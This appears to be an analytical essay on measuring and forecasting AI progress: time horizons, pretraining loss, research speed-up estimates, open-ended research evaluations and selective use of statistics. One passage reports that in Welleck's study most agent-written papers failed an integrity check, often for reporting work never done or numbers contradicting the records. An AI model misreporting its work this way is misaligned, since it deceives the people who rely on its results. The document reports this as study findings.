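Some of the remaining gap also matters less than its size suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If that also holds for OpenAI's tasks, a model needs little extra ability to go from a 12-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, and that increase accounts for a factor of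 2.5 in Naam's ratio.

Naam published replies to critics who argued that the Epoch index might be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, or that some tasks were impossible. The claim about Anthropic is hard to check. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest, least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is much higher than OpenAI's rate, but the companies define both the tasks and success differently. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would help settle the dispute.

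The comparison shows that a manager would be wrong to assume an agent with a horizon of several hours can reliably do ordinary research tasks of that length without supervision. It does not show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33. Naam's claim that internal horizons are also growing more slowly holds clearly at the 80% success threshold. At 50%, the difference is modest, with an implied doubling time of five months for OpenAI and the 3.6 months METR reported in November.

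### Why pretraining loss tells a different story

Pretraining loss, a measure that uses no benchmark tasks, has given conflicting evidence about the pace of progress. Also called log-perplexity, it measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40%, its loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69.

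In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later rate at 4 to 10 times the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in February 2026.

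The measures can differ partly because loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan makes this argument in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. The examples below, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from that reply, show models with nearly equal losses but very different AECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
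|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had similar losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested how progress on the loss could speed up without progress on the indexes speeding up. Both indexes let models use extra output tokens flexibly, for example to reason before answering, and models differ in how well they do this. Suppose a company's models gain 20 index points a year. At first, 18 points come from better use of tokens and 2 from better pretraining. Later, 6 come from tokens and 14 from pretraining. The index still rises by 20 points a year, even though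 pretraining now contributes seven times as much.

METR presents this as a possible explanation in a note that had less review than its reports. The explanation would be fairly easy to test by giving every model the same low limit on output tokens. If it is right, scores under that limit should start improving faster in early 2026, as the loss does.

Even the break in the loss may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. Anthropic's figures fit it reasonably well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two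 companies measure loss on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss and other measures to set limits that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but said that companies could alter a model's loss by changing how they train or test it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic wants to track several measures together, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

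### Do benchmark scores predict the speed of research?

Predicting research speed from benchmark scores requires a measure of speed that doesn't come from benchmarks. METR's public estimate for Anthropic lacks one because it uses AECI, a benchmark index, to measure both model improvement and research speed. If Anthropic began training its models more closely to the benchmarks in the index, its research would appear to speed up even if nothing else had changed.

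The companies' other records mostly count activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2025, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the available compute had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these counts suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become bottlenecks. As in the study of GitHub developers, the gains in Anthropic's figures shrink from one measure to the next: staff reported a gain of about 12-fold, code rose 8-fold, and the index rose about twice as fast. These figures have different baselines, so the comparison is only approximate.

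Forecasters who followed the benchmarks closely did not anticipate the result. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Scores did rise before the apparent acceleration, as a leading indicator should, but these experts still underestimated its size. One company over one year is also too little evidence to estimate a general relationship.

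The timing is uncertain too. dprkay expects a better model to take some months to affect the next one, because researchers have to learn to use it and training takes time. A company could measure both the delay and the effect by giving a new model to randomly chosen research teams a few months early. It could then give every team the same compute and compare how many of each team's ideas improved a large training run.

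## Selective measures in optimistic and sceptical accounts

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, two groups set out different views of AI's near future. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. Both groups expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they rely on different measures.

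### What the AI Futures forecast relies on

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the arrival of superhuman AI researchers as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

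METR's estimate was the group's most important piece of evidence. If the pace at Anthropic doubled and 80% of the increase was due to AI, then AI made progress 2 / 1.2 = 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. But METR's range was wide, and at its lower end of 1.3, the same calculation gives only 1.2.

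The group then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in six ways.

| Method | Main input | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of speed gains | Workers' self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of automation levels | Anthropic's graph of its own research tasks | Late 2027 |
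| Speed gain per point on the capabilities index | Index scores, with or without self-reports | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Assumes that better software alone can drive rapid progress | During 2027 |
| The group's full model | Only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

At least three of these methods depend on evidence from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker support than six independent sources would provide. None of the main inputs tests whether agents can do open-ended research.

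Time horizons have also become less central to the group's forecasts. The group's original model used them to predict when an AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon would be long enough for that point, and people disagree about how sharply the trend should accelerate. Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, their term for how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

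Their simplest version assumes that the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubled every five months and that engineers would become dispensable at a 20-fold speedup. On those estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes only the starting value.

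| Engineers' present speed with AI | Source of the figure | Engineers become dispensable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | METR's second trial, new developers | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as a lower bound because METR thought developers had withheld the tasks on which AI helped most. That is reasonable, but any estimate of the remaining gain depends largely on how much one trusts Anthropic's employees.

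Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks their reported speed gains are far too high. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into a speed gain of about 1.3 times. But GPT-5.2 is also useful, so the answers measure only the improvement since that model, and the gain over working without AI must be larger.

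His stronger objection is that METR did not rule out increased computing power for experiments as a cause of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

The group's comparison with its own scenario also changed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. By August the estimate was 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Both kinds of comparison can be correct, because the earlier ones averaged many predictions and the November one concerned a single quantity. A reader who saw only one kind would misjudge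 the scenario's accuracy.

The best defence of the group's choices is that the speed of research inside an AI company is much closer to what the group wants to forecast than a score on self-contained tasks is. The group also published probabilities beforehand, so anyone can see how badly its model missed. The change of measure in August does not look self-serving either, because time horizons, speed gains and revenue gave similar dates at the time, and the group kept all three available in its online model. When it graded its scenario, it used the 65% figure as its headline, even though averaging over individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75% or 84%.

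### What the institutional account relies on

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, to study what limits AI's effects on society. In its example from medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so when a cure arrives depends on whether regulators and companies can make trials faster. A test of how well AI designs drugs would not measure whether trials are getting faster.

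They also question the usual evidence about AI research itself. They accept that AI has improved rapidly on tasks with easily verifiable results, which most evaluations use. But they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones, and cite their first attempt to measure how AI performs on the open-ended ones.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a method called shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of a good but unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. In two tests, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents' mistakes included misjudging what was good enough to publish and failing to abandon dead ends.

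Two papers are a very small sample. An agent whose work was good enough 30% of the time would still fail both tests 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The graders had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. The researchers had a fair reason for choosing these graders, since ordinary peer review is overloaded and erratic, but the results would be more convincing if the graders didn't know whether a person or an agent wrote each paper.

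Other tests do support the claim of a gap. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 met all the conditions set by the scientists who had proposed the topics, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often for reporting work the agents had never done or numbers that contradicted the records. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement.

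The evidence that the gap is *growing* is weaker. Researchers need to repeat a test to show growth, and these were first results. Pass-or-fail grading also hides progress below the pass mark, so the gap would appear to widen even if AI systems were improving at the same rate on both kinds of task. On METR's tasks that require judgement, AI systems had gone from well below METR's standard to roughly meeting it over a year. Owen and Bye's percentage can measure such partial progress.

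Open-ended tests include the hard-to-verify parts of research that coding benchmarks leave out and that can hold up a whole project. A shadow evaluation is therefore better than a coding benchmark for judging whether AI can replace researchers.

A shadow evaluation is a poor test of whether AI is speeding researchers up. If engineering takes 60% of the time on a project, an agent that did all of it instantly would make the project 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast and still fail every shadow evaluation. METR's estimate of a doubling is therefore consistent with the rejection of the two papers.

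The institutional account is also hard to test, much like the optimists' appeal to delay. If AI's effects stay small, bottlenecks can explain it, and if they become large, quick adaptation by institutions can. Kapoor and colleagues introduce their position with four theses that contain no dates or amounts. The position would be easier to test if they predicted, for instance, how much AI would shorten clinical trials by 2030.

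### How METR's slowdown result was quoted

Sceptics often cite METR's 2025 finding that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. METR had foreseen that people might conclude that AI coding tools are useless. It considered using the chart title to say instead that developers overestimate AI's benefits, which was statistically stronger and more likely to hold elsewhere. But METR was confident that the slowdown was real and decided that hiding it would be misleading, especially since it was in some tension with METR's own research on time horizons.

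METR expected many people to see only the chart, because many readers of its earlier time-horizon chart had assumed that the trend applied to all tasks rather than to software tasks that a program can score. It therefore kept the slowdown in the chart's title and used the surrounding text to explain the developers' experience, the size of their projects and the number of people and tasks in the trial.

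These precautions help stop people from overgeneralising the result to other workers. Reuters, for example, wrote in its headline that AI had slowed "some experienced" developers. The precautions do less to stop people from quoting the number after the tools have changed. The paper's title includes "Early-2025 AI", but anyone who repeats only "19% slower" drops the date.

*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, handles the result better. It reports the slowdown alongside METR's later trial, which suggested a speedup, and adds that problems with the later trial's method limit confidence in that finding. Optimists need to be equally careful with the later trial's 18% time saving, which comes from only ten developers.

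### What "95% of AI pilots fail" counted

The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that MIT's Project NANDA released in the summer of 2025. Fortune put the claim in a headline that August, and it spread widely. The report drew on interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

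Its 5% success rate refers to AI tools built for a specific task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 5% is a share of all the organisations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, 25% (5 / 20) succeeded.

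The report also gave figures for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 50% of organisations had piloted and 40% had put into use.

| Share that succeeded | Task-specific tools | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Of all organisations | 5% | 40% |
| Of organisations that ran a pilot | 25% | 80% |

The same data could therefore support headlines saying that 95%, 75% or 20% of companies had failed with AI. The 20% figure would be too generous, because the report found that chatbots mostly helped individual workers without visibly affecting profits. But the report encouraged the 95% headline by saying that 95% of organisations were getting no return. Many of those organisations had not tried the tools in question, and a firm that hasn't measured a return may still have one.

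A failure rate of 75% would still be a poor result, and it suggests that companies found task-specific tools hard to introduce. However, the figures come mainly from interviews in the first half of 2025, before agents were widely used, so they are weak evidence about companies' experience in late 2026.

### Five choices that can change the conclusion

Both optimists and sceptics can use the same five choices to get the answer they prefer, often without noticing.

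| Choice | Makes AI look more impressive | Makes AI look less impressive |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Time horizons doubled every 135 days in 2025 | They doubled every 210 days over the longer run |
| Denominator | OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs | They succeeded on 25% of tasks writing the code that runs models |
| Success threshold | Agents met 65% of Epoch's requirements | Epoch would have accepted none of the work |
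| Replacing a measure | Moving from time horizons to workers' self-reports | Moving from solved benchmarks to open-ended tests |
| Age of the result | Writing took 40% less time in a 2023 experiment | Programming took 19% more time in early 2025 |

The first row comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). Time horizons grow 6.5-fold in a year if they double every 135 days, and 3.3-fold if they double every 210 days. Greenblatt avoided a misleading choice by giving both doubling times, along with 185 days for 2024, and concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than before. Choosing a start date selectively is related to the problem with chip density in the stagnation debate, where people chose an indicator because it had already done well.

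Even a single article can give different impressions of AI progress, depending on which tasks its headline percentage covers. TechRadar used several titles for Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. One leads with the 79% and adds that agents "stumble on core software engineering". According to another, agents finish 46% of "multi-hour" research tasks, although OpenAI's 46% applies only to tasks of two to four hours.

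Changing the success threshold has a similar effect. For example, Naam's 33-fold gap between METR's horizons and OpenAI's would roughly halve at a 50% success rate.

Replacing a measure is often justified, because a saturated benchmark no longer provides useful information and a better measure may become available. A change is suspicious when someone makes it just after results on the old measure begin to contradict their view. Reporting both measures for a year or so, as the AI Futures Project did in August, lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the change.

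An old result is still useful for describing the period it covers. It becomes misleading when someone writes "AI makes programmers slower" in the present tense, or assumes that a gain found with beginners in 2023 applies to experts today.

### Which measures forecasters misjudged

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts offer some evidence about which measures are hard to predict. According to Mogensen and Stockton, she came third in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. When she reviewed her answers, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

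In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. At the long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year, the longest horizon would reach just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her estimate above that because recent progress seemed faster.

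Cotra (2026) soon changed her mind. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Agents had also built a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

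By autumn, Cotra's January forecast looked better than her revision. Naam's comparison used a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, and coverage of METR's November update described tasks of about a working week. Both are close to or within her original range of 15 to 40 hours. The check is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks by then, and unreleased models may do better. Cotra had moved her forecast more than fourfold in response to a very uncertain estimate, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, though she noted the uncertainty and said she did not take the number literally.

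Forecasters have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than its authors later measured, while their August 2026 model underestimated the chance of the acceleration METR reported in November. Revenue was higher than Cotra expected in the same year that benchmark results were lower. Shifting every forecast towards faster or slower progress would therefore have improved some and worsened others.

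Cotra also doubts that time horizons will remain meaningful above 100 hours. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but people can split a month-long software project into smaller tasks. An agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects, if other agents can divide up the work and keep good records. She mentions a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by how long a large team of people would take, which would distinguish tasks that are merely big from those that extra workers can't speed up.

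### Cotra's early signs

According to Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra wants real-world evidence before anyone raises the alarm about rapid AI progress, above all observed productivity inside AI companies. She recommends tracking several other things as well:

- the share of changes to a company's code that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed
- how much authority companies give AI over higher-level decisions
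- randomised trials, including trials of companies' own new tools on their own staff
- each company's highest internal benchmark scores, published on a fixed schedule such as every three months

The share of code changes that AI approves without human review is more informative than the share of code that AI writes, which company leaders like to quote, because human review is one of the main bottlenecks in software. But a company could easily inflate this measure by letting AI approve more changes without improving its software, so it should also publish the number of serious faults. A fixed publication schedule prevents companies from choosing the most flattering moment to report, and from staying silent about a powerful model that they haven't released.

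Cotra also values the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and successful forecasters for detailed predictions about the next six months, year and five years. The questions include benchmark scores and whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI. People can later check who was right and about which measures.

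Companies may refuse to publish such sensitive data. They could send it to an organisation that publishes only industry totals, but Cotra thinks people would guess which figures belonged to which company because there are so few leading companies. A government agency could collect the data confidentially, but she prefers publication because the useful indicators are still changing, and a small agency might struggle to interpret them in time or to convince others of a danger they couldn't verify.

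### Measuring organisations as well as agents

Nearly all these indicators describe one model or one worker. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that the economically relevant unit is the organisation, because firms combine people with different skills. In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, so a low score on either skill limits it. Either worker alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5.

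An AI that scored 3 for both skills would beat either worker on an individual test but lose to the team. This could help explain why AI can match people on many benchmarks while having little effect on the economy.

The paper separates competence from coordination, meaning how well agents work together as their number grows. In the example, the most productive firm size is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1,

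where *c* is the average coordination score. At *c* = 0.75 the best size is 6 workers, at 0.9 it is 16.5 and at 0.95 it is 34. At 1 or above there is no limit, and larger firms always produce more per worker. A modest improvement in coordination could therefore transform an industry, and a benchmark that tests one agent at a time would not detect it.

This suggests giving the same project to teams of one, five and 25 agents and measuring how output per agent changes. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, and another in which adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. Those results are too old to describe current agents, which is a reason to repeat the studies regularly. The scenarios in Imas and colleagues' paper follow from the assumptions of a theoretical model and are not forecasts, so nobody yet knows whether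 such a measure would predict changes in output or employment.

### Fixing measures and thresholds in advance

People can still use new indicators selectively if they choose among them after seeing the results. Researchers can prevent this by publishing in advance the measure, starting date, denominator, success threshold and date of the check. They should also name the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, points out that people who discuss AI "timelines" may mean the arrival of a capability, its effect on the physical world or the moment when humans can no longer change course. Two people can therefore give dates years apart without disagreeing about the pace of progress.

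Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their shadow evaluations regularly with better models, which could test both accounts from November 2026. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, agents should by then be writing papers that experts accept. If the institutional account is right about a growing gap, agents should still be failing to do so while their scores on verifiable tasks continue to rise.

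Optimists and sceptics could agree now on 20 unpublished papers for each round, graders who don't know whether a person or an agent did the work, and the acceptance rates that would count against each view. An agent whose work was good enough 30% of the time would have less than a 0.1% chance of failing on all 20 papers, compared with a 49% chance of failing on both if there were only two. The graders should also score each paper on a scale, to show progress below the acceptance threshold. A separate measure of how much time the agents save researchers would show whether AI was speeding up research before it could do the whole job.
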